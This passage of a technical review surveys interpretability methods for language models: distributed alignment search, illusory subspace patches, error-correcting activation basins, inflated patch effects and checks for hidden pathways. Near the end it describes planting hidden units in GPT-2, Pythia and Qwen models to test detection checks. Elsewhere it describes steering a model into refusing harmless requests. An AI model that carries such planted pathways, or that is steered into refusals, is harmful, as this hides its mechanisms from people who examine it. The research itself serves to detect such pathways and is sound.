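The patched state (3, 2, 1) gives different verdicts on different claims:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Moving the state along v can set the output to 5 | True, since the patch does it |
| The state's component along v carries information about x | True, since it equals x/√2 on every natural input |
| The network sends x to the output through h₂ | False, since h₂ is zero on every natural input |

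Divergence is a problem only for the third claim, because the first is about the intervention itself and the second rests on unpatched states.

Grant and colleagues conclude that nobody can write a complete list of harmless divergences for every purpose. For any such list, someone could loosen the claim to permit a divergence it excludes, and the list would change. They also admit that they have no general method for deciding whether a divergence harms a given claim.

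Grant and colleagues think many practical projects can manage with a large enough set of test interventions. This is reasonable when the aim is to predict what similar interventions will do, as when choosing a steering vector. It doesn't help someone who wants a complete account of the mechanism. For that purpose, they regard any divergence outside the null-space as potentially harmful.

The obvious weakness of this defence is that any patch is harmless if the claim it supports is weak enough. Suppose a researcher reports that a model "represents" something along a direction but, when challenged, says only that the direction can change the output. The divergence still mattered to the stronger claim, which is the one readers took from the result.

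### Separating causes that always occur together

Researchers can answer some questions only by using unnatural states. In ordinary English, "this" goes with a singular noun and "these" with a plural one. A model given "This key" or "These keys" could base its verb on either word, and both hypotheses predict the same verb for every grammatical prompt. To tell them apart, a researcher has to combine "this" with a plural noun, either in the text or in the model's internal states.

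Suppose two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, are equal on every natural input. Three networks that output h₁, h₂ and (h₁ + h₂)/2 respectively then behave identically on those inputs, and no patch that keeps the coordinates equal can distinguish them. Copying only h₁ from a state of (3, 3) into one of (1, 1) does distinguish them, because it creates the unnatural state (3, 1), for which the networks output 3, 1 and 2.

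The theorem on patch-closed sets shows that this conflict is general. It requires that the causes' values can combine freely. Two causes that always occur together violate this condition, so any patch that separates them will diverge. A rule against divergent states would therefore forbid the experiment in the cases where natural data can't separate their effects. Researchers already use divergent states deliberately. Grant and colleagues cite noise-based patching and causal scrubbing, a method for testing proposed circuits, which both introduce divergence to check whether a circuit is sufficient and complete.

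However, the experiment shows what the network does when the two causes disagree, and it may handle disagreement with parts it doesn't normally use. Consider a fourth network,

y = h₁ + ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

On natural inputs the ReLU gives zero, so the output equals h₁. Copying only h₂ from (3, 3) into (1, 1) gives (1, 3), and the output rises to 1 + 2 = 3. This patch works only through a unit that is inactive on natural inputs, so it wrongly suggests that h₂ normally controls the output. Here the reverse patch reveals the error, because copying h₂ from (1, 1) into (3, 3) gives (3, 1) and leaves the output at 3. Patching in both directions takes little compute, but a network could contain a second inactive unit that makes the reverse patch succeed as well.

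### The reply from the developers of DAS

In January 2024, Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, made the most direct challenge to the idea of an interpretability illusion. They objected to the definition, the geometry and the experiments.

Makelov and colleagues had split a trained direction v into a part r that the layer's output matrix W reads and a part n that it ignores. Since Wn = 0, patching along v changes the layer's output by

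((s − h)·n + (s − h)·r) Wr

where s and h are the source and target states. The first term is the contribution of differences that W would normally discard. Wu and colleagues define the illusion effect as the model's output after patching along v, minus its output after patching along r alone. On this definition, a direction is illusory if it loses most of its effect without n.

They then apply the definition to h₃ in the three-number network, the unit that Makelov and colleagues treat as truly carrying x. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the direction (0, 0, 1) splits into r = (0, 0.4, 0.2) and n = (0, −0.4, 0.8). With x = 1 and x′ = 5, patching along the whole direction gives an output of 5, while patching along r alone gives 1.8. The faithful direction loses 80% of its effect, so the definition classes it as an illusion.

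This counterexample depends on the length of r. The formula for patching one direction assumes a vector of length 1, but Wu and colleagues leave r at its original length of about 0.45, which shrinks the movement twice over. They note that the code by Makelov and colleagues rescales r to length 1, and they state that this would make the illusion effect larger. Working through the numbers gives the opposite result:

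| Direction | Whole direction | r at its original length | r rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃, supposedly faithful | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, supposedly illusory | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

With rescaling, the test no longer rejects h₃, but it doesn't reject the supposedly illusory direction either. The toy network outputs a single number, so the readable part of every direction points along (0, 2, 1). The network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. In GPT-2, where W has 768 outputs, the rescaled test removed most of the feed-forward direction's effect.

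The geometric objection is stronger. Earlier layers determine the directions in which natural states vary, and nothing in training prevents later layers from ignoring some of that variation. In the toy network, the natural states lie along (1, 0, 1), which has a component in the null-space of the output weights. A faithful direction will also often have a component that later layers ignore, so finding such a component is not evidence of error. Wu and colleagues accept the prediction that directions like the one in GPT-2 will be common in feed-forward layers, but call this "a simple fact about the geometry of representations".

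That is a good answer to the claim that overlap with the null-space is itself a fault. It is less effective against the rescaled test, because overlap alone doesn't make a direction fail. If v points exactly along s − h, patching along v and patching along the rescaled r both change the layer's output by W(s − h), however much of v lies in the null-space of W. The GPT-2 direction failed because the null-space part differed between prompts much more than the part that affects the output did.

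Wu and colleagues also write that interchange interventions stay within the set of natural states by construction. This is true at the patched site when the whole state is patched, but patching only a subspace can produce a state outside the set, such as (3, 2, 1).

### One network, two correct descriptions

An appendix to the reply asks whether the toy network has a single true mechanism. Using v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 as one of the axes, Wu and colleagues rewrite its computation as

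y = x − x + x

The first two terms are the cancelling signals along v and (1, −1, 0)/√2 from the previous section, and the third is h₃. A researcher could match the variable x to either h₃ or v, and swapping in the source's value of either one would produce the source's output. In this example, intervening on the remaining coordinates would distinguish the two descriptions. But Wu and colleagues expect large models to have several fully correct descriptions, especially when the hypothesis is simple and the network is complex.

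They would therefore take a confirmed case in a real model as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure". The network contains a route from that direction to the output, and a method that finds the route has found something real. This is true, but if two incompatible alignments both count as correct, a high IIA can't support a claim that the network uses one rather than the other.

Makelov and colleagues had already judged cancelling signals unlikely, though they concede that patching whole components and patching subspaces can lead to conflicting explanations, with no agreed way to choose between them. Researchers have found some precedent for cancellation in attention heads that push against the model's own answer. Wu and colleagues don't address the experiment with random weights, which is important evidence on the other side because a route through random weights is also real causal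 structure but contains nothing that the layer learned.

### What the GPT-2 experiments can support

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. The feed-forward direction had an IIA of about 4%, which they regard as a failure to find anything. If they are right, DAS gave no false result to explain. By comparison, GPT-2 performs the task correctly about 92% of the time, and in their own work on another model, DAS reached an IIA of around 85% even on unfamiliar kinds of input.

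They add that the percentage of the logit difference removed can exaggerate an effect. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half of the logit difference without changing anything noticeable. The arithmetic is right, but the GPT-2 experiment started from a much larger logit difference, about 3.5 on average, or odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. The patch removed 46.7% of that, leaving odds of between 6 and 7 to 1.

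Wu and colleagues then repeated the search with IIA as the score, training on 200 pairs of prompts and testing on an unseen sentence template.

| Site at the last token, layer 8 | IIA |
|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the layer | 11% |
| Output of the attention heads together | 48% |
| Head 6 alone | 0% |
| Heads 6 and 10 together | Under 20% |
| Hidden activations of the feed-forward layer | 4% |
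| Residual stream leaving the layer | About 70% |

These results support DAS in one respect. A researcher who compared sites by IIA would have picked the residual stream, credited the attention heads and passed over the feed-forward layer, which is what the earlier account of the circuit implies.

The same table weakens the argument that a low IIA means there is nothing to find. Earlier work identified heads 6 and 10 as the two in this layer that carry the position of the names, and removing them from the full set of heads lowered IIA the most. Yet every head, including head 6, scored 0% on its own. Wu and colleagues infer that the information is spread over many heads, which is sensible, but it means that a single component can matter and still score 0% on its own. Makelov and colleagues had defended the logit difference for this reason.

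The objection to the factual-recall experiment is harder to answer. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction would probably fail on other facts and supports only the trivial hypothesis that the model returns whatever answer the source prompt had. The indirect-object experiment doesn't have this flaw because it used a separate test set. In the version of their paper published at ICLR 2024, Makelov and colleagues say that the effect appears strongest when the direction overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply by Wu and colleagues and that version, which keeps the word "illusion".

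The two groups therefore disagree less about the facts than their papers' titles suggest. Both expect such directions to be common, and both found that the same site was the best place to look for the position of the names. In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz still treated the dormant pathway interpretation as disputed.

### How networks absorb disturbances

Networks also recover from changes that affect their layers' outputs. Researchers first studied this as self-repair. According to Makelov and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues showed in 2023 that after an intervention disables one component of a language model, later components that are normally inactive can take over part of its work. Rushing and Nanda reported further evidence of error correction in 2024.

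Self-repair limits the damage an intervention does, but it also distorts the measurement. Suppose a head normally adds 3 to a logit difference, and a backup head adds 2 only when the first head is ablated. Ablating the first head then lowers the logit difference by only 1, so the head appears a third as important as it is. The backup head also fits the definition of a hidden pathway, because it is inactive on natural states but affects the output under the intervention.

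*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, by Finlayson and colleagues (October 2026), looks for a general geometric basis for this kind of error correction. The experiments covered Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, with natural activations from random positions in large text collections. The main tool is a spherical probe:

1. Take a natural activation x and a random direction u of length 1, perpendicular to x.
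2. Form the circle γ(θ) = ‖x‖(x̂ cos θ + u sin θ), where x̂ is x rescaled to length 1. The circle passes through x at 0° and −x at 180°, and all its points are as long as x.
3. Run every point on the circle through a block f of one or more layers.
4. Measure the norm growth, ‖f(γ(θ))‖/‖γ(θ)‖, and the speed at which the output moves as θ changes.

Compared with other parts of the circle, the block draws neighbouring states together where the output moves slowly and spreads them apart where it moves fast. In some experiments, Finlayson and colleagues removed all context except a beginning-of-text marker to isolate the feed-forward layers, which seem to do most of the correcting.

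In the middle layers of all the models, natural activations lay in a basin, a range of angles where the norm grew modestly, with much higher growth on either side. At several layers, the natural activation was on a small peak inside the basin. The output also moved slowly near natural activations and fastest at roughly 90° from them, so the layers dampen small disturbances more than large ones.

To see whether this was special to natural states, Finlayson and colleagues made three kinds of synthetic state:

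| Synthetic state | How they made it | Position on the growth curve |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-matched | A random direction with a natural length | Outside the basin |
| Shuffled | Each coordinate shuffled separately among natural states | In the basin, but off the peak |
| Gaussian | A random draw with the natural mean and covariance | In the basin, but off the peak, or on a very small one in Qwen |

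Researchers injected synthetic states at different layers and tracked how their norms grew. The growth rate was abnormal at first but approached the natural rate over later layers. In Llama, a norm-matched state moved into a basin almost at once, and a shuffled state eventually reached a peak like those of natural states. These results support the idea that a network can receive an unnatural state and gradually return to normal operation.

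But in the same measurements, the network responded differently to natural and synthetic states before any correction was complete. At the best layer of each model, a simple threshold on norm growth separated natural from Gaussian states with an AUROC of 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo. Many synthetic states shrank as they passed through a layer, which requires the layer's update to point partly against the state. This is unlikely to happen by chance in thousands of dimensions. Gaussian states have the same average squared Mahalanobis distance as natural ones, so synthetic states can match the natural distribution on that measure and still get an abnormal response.

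The drift is also weaker evidence of recovery than it may appear, because norm growth is a single number and a state can regain a normal rate in a region that represents something else. Finlayson and colleagues found that natural activations lie in separate basins. Along a circle through two natural activations, the output changed quickly at some point between them, forming a barrier that pairs of synthetic states lacked. The height of this barrier separated natural pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996. A disturbance may fade unless it pushes the state across a barrier, in which case the state may end up in another basin.

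Finlayson and colleagues explain steering as moving activations from one basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals lay in one basin and activations from compliant answers lay in another. Pushing the state at a single token into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. If later layers correct the steered state towards natural refusals, the rest of the run can look normal even though no input would have produced the steered state.

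## The case that the training objective is the problem, not the distance

The arguments so far have been about the state a patch creates, but Tanyel and Ayvaz judge a patch by the size of its effect. In November 2026, they compared learned patches with whole-state patching at the same site and found that the learned patches usually change the output more, even though they change the state less. They attribute most of the difference to the training objective.

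### A part with a larger effect than the whole

In the running example, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model, completes the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source prompt replaces "sweet" and "cherished" with negative words, so the patch should change "great" to "terrible". The patch is applied to the readout, the state at the last position after the last layer. Only a normalisation step and the conversion into logits follow it, so copying the whole readout from the source run changes the logit difference by exactly the total effect, T. The readout has 896 dimensions, but copying only the part along one DAS direction changes the logit difference by 2.98T.

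The same puzzle appears in published results. In Arora and colleagues' CausalGym benchmark, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz also cite a direction for positive and negative sentiment from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). It scored 109.8% at a site where whole-state patching scores exactly 100%.

Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that intervening on a direction found by DAS can have a larger effect than intervening on the whole state, even if DAS has not isolated the concept any more cleanly. Researchers usually take a larger effect as stronger evidence that a direction carries the concept, and so infer that DAS has isolated the concept from other information in the state that interferes with it.

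A subspace patch never moves the state further than whole-state patching does, so the size of the edit can't be used to detect an excessive effect. Distance is not the problem in the sense that a patch can have such an effect without a large shift, but the patched state may still be unnatural.

### Why the effects of the parts add up

Let Δ = s − h be the difference between the source and target states, and let g be the gradient of the logit difference, which gives the rate at which the logit difference rises as the state moves in each direction. For small changes, moving the state by u changes the logit difference by about g·u. This is the first-order approximation. Whole-state patching moves the state by Δ, and patching along v moves it by (v·Δ)v, which gives

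effect of the whole state = g·Δ

effect of the part along v = (v·Δ)(g·v)

Now choose perpendicular unit directions v₁, v₂, …, one for each dimension. A dot product is the sum of the products of the components, so

g·Δ = (v₁·Δ)(g·v₁) + (v₂·Δ)(g·v₂) + …

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, whichever directions we choose. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others have a negative total effect.

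Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with Δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). The two prompts differ only in the first coordinate, but the output responds to both coordinates. The direction halfway between Δ and g is v = (0.924, 0.383).

| What the researcher copies | Movement of the state | Length of the movement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| The part along v | (0.854, 0.354) | 0.924 | 1.207 |
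| The part perpendicular to v | (0.146, −0.354) | 0.383 | −0.207 |

Copying the part along v moves the state by 0.354 in the second coordinate, even though the prompts don't differ in that coordinate. The output responds to that movement, which produces the extra effect. The perpendicular part has a negative effect only because it moves the second coordinate back to where it was. There is no competing feature for v to filter out. Copying only the first coordinate would isolate the difference between the prompts, and its effect is exactly 1.

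If we change the gradient to g = (0, 1), patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between Δ and g has an effect of ½. The first coordinate is then disconnected and the second dormant, as in the illusion Makelov and colleagues describe. The same geometry therefore covers both the illusion and milder cases where patching the whole state also has an effect.

### How the angle limits the effect

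For a single pair of prompts, the largest possible effect of one direction depends on the angle θ between Δ and g:

largest effect / effect of the whole state = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

At 45 degrees, this gives a ratio of 1.207, as in the example. As θ approaches 90 degrees, the ratio grows without limit because the effect of patching the whole state approaches zero. Patching along Δ or g has the same effect as patching the whole state. Patching along a direction strictly between them has a larger effect, and the halfway direction has the largest.

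The formula also holds for a set of pairs if their gradients all point the same way, with Δ replaced by an average change. At the readout, this is nearly true for tasks with two possible answers. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees in such tasks, with the middle half between 73.1 and 83.2 degrees. At the median, the formula gives a largest effect of about 3.3 times the whole-state effect, and across the middle half it gives 2.2 to 4.7 times. Most of the difference between two prompts is evidently irrelevant to the choice between the two answers.

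The angle between Δ and g is 79.7 degrees, so Δ moves the state along g by only 18% of Δ's length. The halfway patch is about 77% as long as Δ, but it moves the state along g by 59% of Δ's length. The angle was measured on training pairs before any direction was trained, and it predicted the largest effect on test pairs with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model.

When the gradients differ between pairs, a matrix takes the place of the angle:

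M = average over pairs of ½(gΔᵀ + Δgᵀ)

The average effect of patching along v is vᵀMv. The largest eigenvalue of M is the largest average effect of any single direction, and the sum of the eigenvalues is the average effect of patching the whole state. The network and the prompts determine M, and the method determines v. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked these first-order results with the proof assistant Lean.

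Patching a single direction can't always have a larger effect than patching the whole state. Suppose one pair of prompts has Δ = g = (1, 0) and another has Δ = g = (0, 1). Whole-state patching has an effect of 1 on each pair, but no single direction can average more than ½. This happens in the task of naming the right person when the prompts use twenty different names. One DAS direction reached a median of 0.15T to 0.23T, depending on the model, while 16-dimensional subspaces reached 1.13T to 1.60T.

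### Changing only the objective

The usual DAS loss, −log p(c), is cross-entropy. If the model gives the predicted answer a probability of 60% on the real source prompt, the loss still favours a patch that raises it to 90%, because it has no term for the model's own probability on that prompt.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether this causes the excess by training DAS from the same random starting directions with different objectives. One alternative was the squared error (e − T)², where e is the effect of the patch on a pair and T is that pair's total effect, which penalizes overshooting as much as falling short. They used 90 tasks, covering grammar, sentiment, facts and names, and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They excluded combinations of task and model with too few test pairs or no clear total effect, which left 1,168 cases.

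In 1,124 of these cases, some direction at the readout had an effect significantly above T. Cross-entropy DAS exceeded T in 1,096 of them, and its median effect ranged from 1.64T to 3.00T across models. With the squared error, the effect differed from T by a median of 3.0%. Training cross-entropy DAS for ten times as long left its effect about the same, so unfinished training doesn't explain the excess.

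Of the 28 exceptions, 27 involved words such as "ever", which needs a negative word such as "no" earlier in the sentence. In these cases the patch should replace "ever" with another word, but the models already gave "ever" a probability of less than 1%. Lowering that probability further would barely reduce the cross-entropy loss, although it would increase the logit difference. The exceptions therefore fit the explanation that the loss determines the direction.

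A defender of DAS could reply that the whole state contains a second feature that counteracts the first. CausalGym's agreement tasks could include such a feature, because they may change "senators" to "minister", which changes the noun as well as its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that changed only the number. DAS still exceeded T in all 84 cases, by about as much as before, and changing only the noun had no average effect. These results rule out the change of noun, the most obvious candidate, but not some other feature of plural words.

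Testing on new examples doesn't remove the excess either. In tasks about facts, there were 224 cases with unfamiliar prompts where some direction could exceed T, and DAS exceeded it in 223 of them. A direction can generalise well and still have an exaggerated effect, since the exaggeration may be the same for every example. When the new examples had a different construction, the excess often disappeared, mainly because no direction exceeded T any longer.

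*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) identifies a more extreme problem with learned alignments. If the map between a network's states and a hypothesis's variables can be any function, then under mild conditions any algorithm can match any network. In its experiments, such maps reached almost perfect IIA even in networks with random weights. Restricting the map to straight directions prevents that result, but it doesn't prevent the excess, because one direction is enough to produce it.

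### Matching the source run's distribution

Concept DAS (CDAS), a method that Yuntai Bao and colleagues published in 2026, also avoids rewarding ever larger effects. It patches a subspace in the same way as DAS but trains the patched model to match the probabilities that the unmodified model gives to every next token on the source prompt. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

JS(p, q) = ½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m), with m = ½(p + q)

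where p and q are the two distributions and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The loss is zero only if p and q are identical, so making the right answer too probable increases it. At the readout, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median effect of 0.91T to 1.06T for CDAS, depending on the model.

*Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering* (Bao, 2026) stresses that CDAS is for steering and can't replace DAS as a general way to locate variables. For example, suppose the target question has options A to D and the answer is C, the third option. The source question has options E to H and the answer is F, the second option. If a patch transfers only the position of the answer, the model should choose the target's second option, B. But the source run gives B hardly any probability, so training the patch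 to match the source's distribution can't make the model choose B.

The results agree with this. Bao compared the IIA of CDAS and DAS in Gemma 2 2B on one set of multiple-choice questions, averaged over layers. For the letter of the answer, CDAS reached 93% and DAS 88%. For its position, CDAS reached only 42%, close to the 43% for whole-state patching, while DAS reached 76%. An objective based on the source run prevents overshooting but also restricts the hypotheses a researcher can test.

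### Sites inside the network

At most sites inside a network, whole-state patching doesn't produce exactly the total effect, T, because later layers also read positions that the patch leaves unchanged. Its effect at these sites, G, has to be measured and can exceed T. In Pythia-410m, for example, copying the states of the adjective and the verb in a movie review produced about 120% of T at two middle layers. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore use G instead of T as the reference at such sites, and call a learned effect inflated if it exceeds G.

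They compared DAS with whole-state patching in six models of 124 million to 1 billion parameters. Of the sites they tested, 18,221 were ones that the difference between the prompts could reach, each at the last token of one part of the sentence. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them (90%), and the median excess at those sites was 0.14T. At the word "cherished" in layer 10 of the running example, the effect was 0.09T for whole-state patching and 0.86T for DAS.

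Whole-state patching could underestimate a site that matters only in combination with another, so Tanyel and Ayvaz also measured how much the site added when they patched one other part of the sentence in the same layer. They call the larger of the two results G\*. DAS still exceeded G\* at 15,998 sites.

At 4,300 sites, DAS had a significant effect even though G\* was not significantly above zero. Tanyel and Ayvaz call these effects off-route because whole-state patching provides no evidence that information about the answer passes through the site. They note that such effects outwardly resemble the pernicious divergence described by Grant and colleagues. The median effect is 0.04T, and nine in ten are below 0.43T. A map of DAS effects would therefore include many misleading sites, but most of their effects would be small.

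Changing the objective also changes the results inside the network, although aiming at T is no longer enough:

| Objective | At the readout | Inside the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Median of 1.64T to 3.00T, depending on the model | Median of 0.11T above G over all sites; 4,300 off-route sites |
| Squared error aimed at T | Median of 3.0% from T | Median of 0.09T above G over all sites; 4,354 off-route sites |
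| CDAS | Median of 0.91T to 1.06T, depending on the model | 3,720 off-route sites |
| Squared error aimed at G | Same target as T | Close to G |

T is the wrong target for a site that normally contributes only a small part of it, because training toward T pushes that site to produce the whole effect. Training toward G removes most of the excess, but this is limited evidence, since training toward an effect of G should produce one if possible. The result shows that the excess is avoidable, but it does not show that the network uses the resulting direction.

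An excess can also arise without training. Outside the name-completion tasks, the difference between class averages had 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. The untrained direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect. The excess comes from the choice of direction, and the training objective matters because it determines that choice.

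### How a patch can redirect attention

Much of the excess inside the network comes from changes in attention. An attention head at the last position gives each earlier position a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If a position has a weight of α and its score rises by δ while the other scores stay the same, its new weight is

αe^δ / (αe^δ + 1 − α)

Suppose the attention weight is 1% and the score doesn't respond to anything that differs between the two prompts. To first order, whole-state patching then leaves the weight at 1%. But if a is the gradient of the score, patching along v changes the score by (v·a)(v·Δ), the same form as the change in the logit difference. The direction halfway between a and Δ raises the score by half the product of their lengths. If the product is 14, the score rises by 7 and the weight rises from 1% to 92%. The last position then receives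 information from a place that would otherwise contribute very little to it.

To measure the role of attention, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches with the attention weights frozen at their values in the target run. Freezing removed 58% of the total extra effect that DAS had over whole-state patching. Whole-state patching kept 90% of its own effect, so freezing didn't disable every patch. At the off-route sites, freezing removed 75% of the effect of DAS.

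The share of the effect that freezing removed depended on the task and the site. It was much larger in sentences with words such as "ever" than in subject-verb agreement. At one off-route site, the last word of "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very", it was only 12%. The formula for a single head explains only part of the pattern. It describes the first layer that reads the patched site, but the largest increase in attention often came in a later layer. The formula also predicted the role of attention no better than simple measures such as the size of Δ.

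### A second look at the CausalGym ranking

CausalGym scores a patch by how much it changes the log odds of the source's answer over the target's. For each method, Arora and colleagues took the best position in every layer and averaged over layers. Since DAS is the only method they tested that trains on the model's output, they also ran control tasks in which the right answers were two arbitrary words, "dog" and "give". They call the score minus the control score selectivity. Selectivity can exceed the score because some control scores are negative. The results for Pythia-1b, averaged over 29 grammatical tasks, were:

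| How the direction was chosen | Score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear classifier (probe) | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between class averages | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Direction of greatest variance | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.04 |

DAS scores almost three times as high as the next method but is less selective. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of its advantage comes from having access to the outputs during training. They also describe whole-state patching as "a significantly more expressive intervention than any methods we tested", which makes its lower score even more surprising.

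Tanyel and Ayvaz divided every published score by that of whole-state patching. DAS scored clearly higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size. The other methods scored higher in only 112 of 1,740.

They also found that the released code mistakenly swaps the token positions of the source and target prompts, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected this in five models, the difference between class averages reached 96% to 98% of the whole-state score on those tasks, up from 58% to 78%. This is close to what the first-order theory predicts for a direction that follows the natural change. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times the whole-state score, so the error had made some of the other methods look worse but hadn't caused DAS's lead.

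Better localisation doesn't explain why DAS scored higher than whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the maps for six models and looked at the site where DAS did best in each layer. Whole-state patching had about the same effect there as at its own best site.

The comparison supports some of the original conclusions. In sentences that begin with "No" or "The", Arora and colleagues had traced the negation from the first word to "that", then to the auxiliary verb and finally to the main verb. Whole-state patching in Pythia-1b shows the same path. But from layer 6 onward, DAS also has an effect of 1.1T to 1.4T at the first word, while whole-state patching has at most 0.06T. Freezing attention removes at least 97% of the DAS effect. A researcher who used only the DAS map could wrongly conclude that the model still relies on the first word at those layers.

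The published sentiment direction is weaker evidence for the puzzle than it first seemed. When Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained it, it scored 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. That interval includes 100%, so the original score of 109.8% may have exceeded 100% only by chance.

### What to report alongside a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for any learned patch. For the word "cherished" in layer 10, where DAS has an effect of 0.86T, they work as follows:

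1. Measure G\*, the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. Here it is 0.102T, with an interval from 0.093T to 0.110T.
2. Divide the learned effect by G\*. The result is 8.5, with an interval from 7.8 to 9.3. Because the interval lies above 1, the researcher should attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose, not treat it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If G\* is not above zero but the learned effect is, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site. If the learned effect is also significantly above G\*, report it as off-route. This doesn't apply here, since G\* is small but clearly positive.

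They also recommend repeating the patch with attention frozen. In this case, the effect falls from 0.86T to 0.09T, so 89% of it depended on changes in attention.

Tanyel and Ayvaz call this comparison the route test. It needs at most five patched runs per test pair at a site, once the researcher has chosen which other part of the sentence to patch for G\*. Researchers can use it to check a particular site, whereas control tasks and untrained networks only show whether a method performs too well on a whole task or network.

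IIA often fails to detect the problem. Among the 1,103 readout cases in which DAS had an effect above T, its accuracy was significantly higher than that of whole-state patching in only 555. In 317, both methods got every test pair right, so their IIA was the same even though one had a much larger effect.

### Where the comparison stops working

The first-order theory is accurate at the readout but less accurate inside the network. DAS exceeded the theory's predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention. The measured comparison with whole-state patching doesn't depend on this approximation, but it is limited by the choice of tokens. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched only the last token of each part of a sentence, and G\* adds at most one other part, so they would miss an effect that requires earlier tokens or three parts together. They also studied only base models, which have had no training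 to follow instructions. They tested only patches that copy values between runs, so their numbers don't apply to steering or ablation.

Whole-state patching is a suitable reference only when the hypothesis predicts the source's answer, as it does in all of their tasks. In the multiple-choice example, copying the whole state could transfer the source's answer, F, when the hypothesis predicts B. A learned subspace should outperform the whole state there, because it has to transfer the position of the answer without the letter. A higher IIA than whole-state patching does not indicate inflation in such an experiment.

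Even where the reference is suitable, the ratio measures the size of an effect, not its mechanism. In the three-number network of Makelov and colleagues, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so its ratio is 1 and the comparison does not flag it. Their residual-stream direction in GPT-2 had a larger effect than the whole state, so the comparison would flag it as inflated, although there is better evidence that the network uses it.

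## Can a check find right answers reached by the wrong mechanism?

Neither the size of an effect nor the distance between the patched state and natural ones shows which route through the network produced the effect. A useful check would have to distinguish between two patches that both give the expected answer when only one works through a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues propose such a check. In September 2026, Liu and Chen compared it with other checks, using language models in which they had planted hidden pathways, so they knew which right answers came from the wrong mechanism.

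### Algorithm 1

Grant and colleagues' check, Algorithm 1, is for researchers who treat any divergence in the behavioural null-space as harmless and all other divergence as harmful.

1. Take the intervened state ĥ and find the n natural states nearest to it, using only states from the class that the patch targets.
2. Compute the mean μ of these neighbours and the r directions in which they vary most, and make those directions the columns of a matrix Q. Together they define a flat surface that approximates the natural states near ĥ.
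3. Project the intervened state onto that surface: ĥ′ = μ + QQᵀ(ĥ − μ).
4. Subtract to get the residual, v = ĥ − ĥ′.
5. Add v to each state x in a separate evaluation set and measure how much the output changes, ‖ψ(x + v) − ψ(x)‖, where ψ is the rest of the network.
6. If the largest change is within a chosen tolerance, call the divergence harmless. Otherwise, call it harmful.

Because of the fifth step, a very long residual can pass if later layers ignore it, which no distance measure allows.

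We can try the algorithm on the ReLU network described earlier, where adding the vector δ moved two class B states into class A. B₁ + δ was classified as A only because it activated unit 3, which no natural state activates, while B₂ + δ activated only unit 1, as a natural A state does. The surface is the line through the two natural A states, and the residual is (0, 0, 0, −0.5) for B₁ + δ and (0, 0, 0, 0.5) for B₂ + δ.

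| Natural state | Score | Score with the residual of B₁ + δ | Score with the residual of B₂ + δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The largest change in score is 0.5 for the first residual and 0.25 for the second. With a tolerance of 0.3, the algorithm correctly flags only the patch that relies on unit 3. If the researcher instead uses the predicted class as the output, both verdicts reverse, even though the network, the patches and the evaluation set are the same. The first residual never changes a class, so the patch that relies on unit 3 passes. The second residual moves B₂ into class A, so the other patch fails.

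This can happen because the algorithm measures what the residual does to other states, not whether the patch needed the residual to succeed. It also discards movement along the surface, so a patch that moves much too far in a natural direction may leave almost no residual. Grant and colleagues warn that the algorithm gives only an approximate measure of harmlessness and is least reliable where dormant behavioural changes are likely.

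### Pathways that no benchmark prompt activates

To score a check, a researcher needs interventions whose mechanism is known, but nobody has a complete account of how a real language model works. Liu and Chen avoid this problem by making a small addition to a pretrained model. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

The first of two benchmark tasks is the verb agreement task with "keys" and "cabinet". In the second, the model chooses "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", which combine 20 noun pairs, 20 places and 12 verbs. Liu and Chen kept only prompts that the model answered correctly with a logit difference of more than 1. They intervened on the subject of the sentence in earlier layers and on the last token in a later layer.

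A planted unit sits two or four layers above the site. It reads the normalised input x̃ of that layer's feed-forward part at the last token and computes

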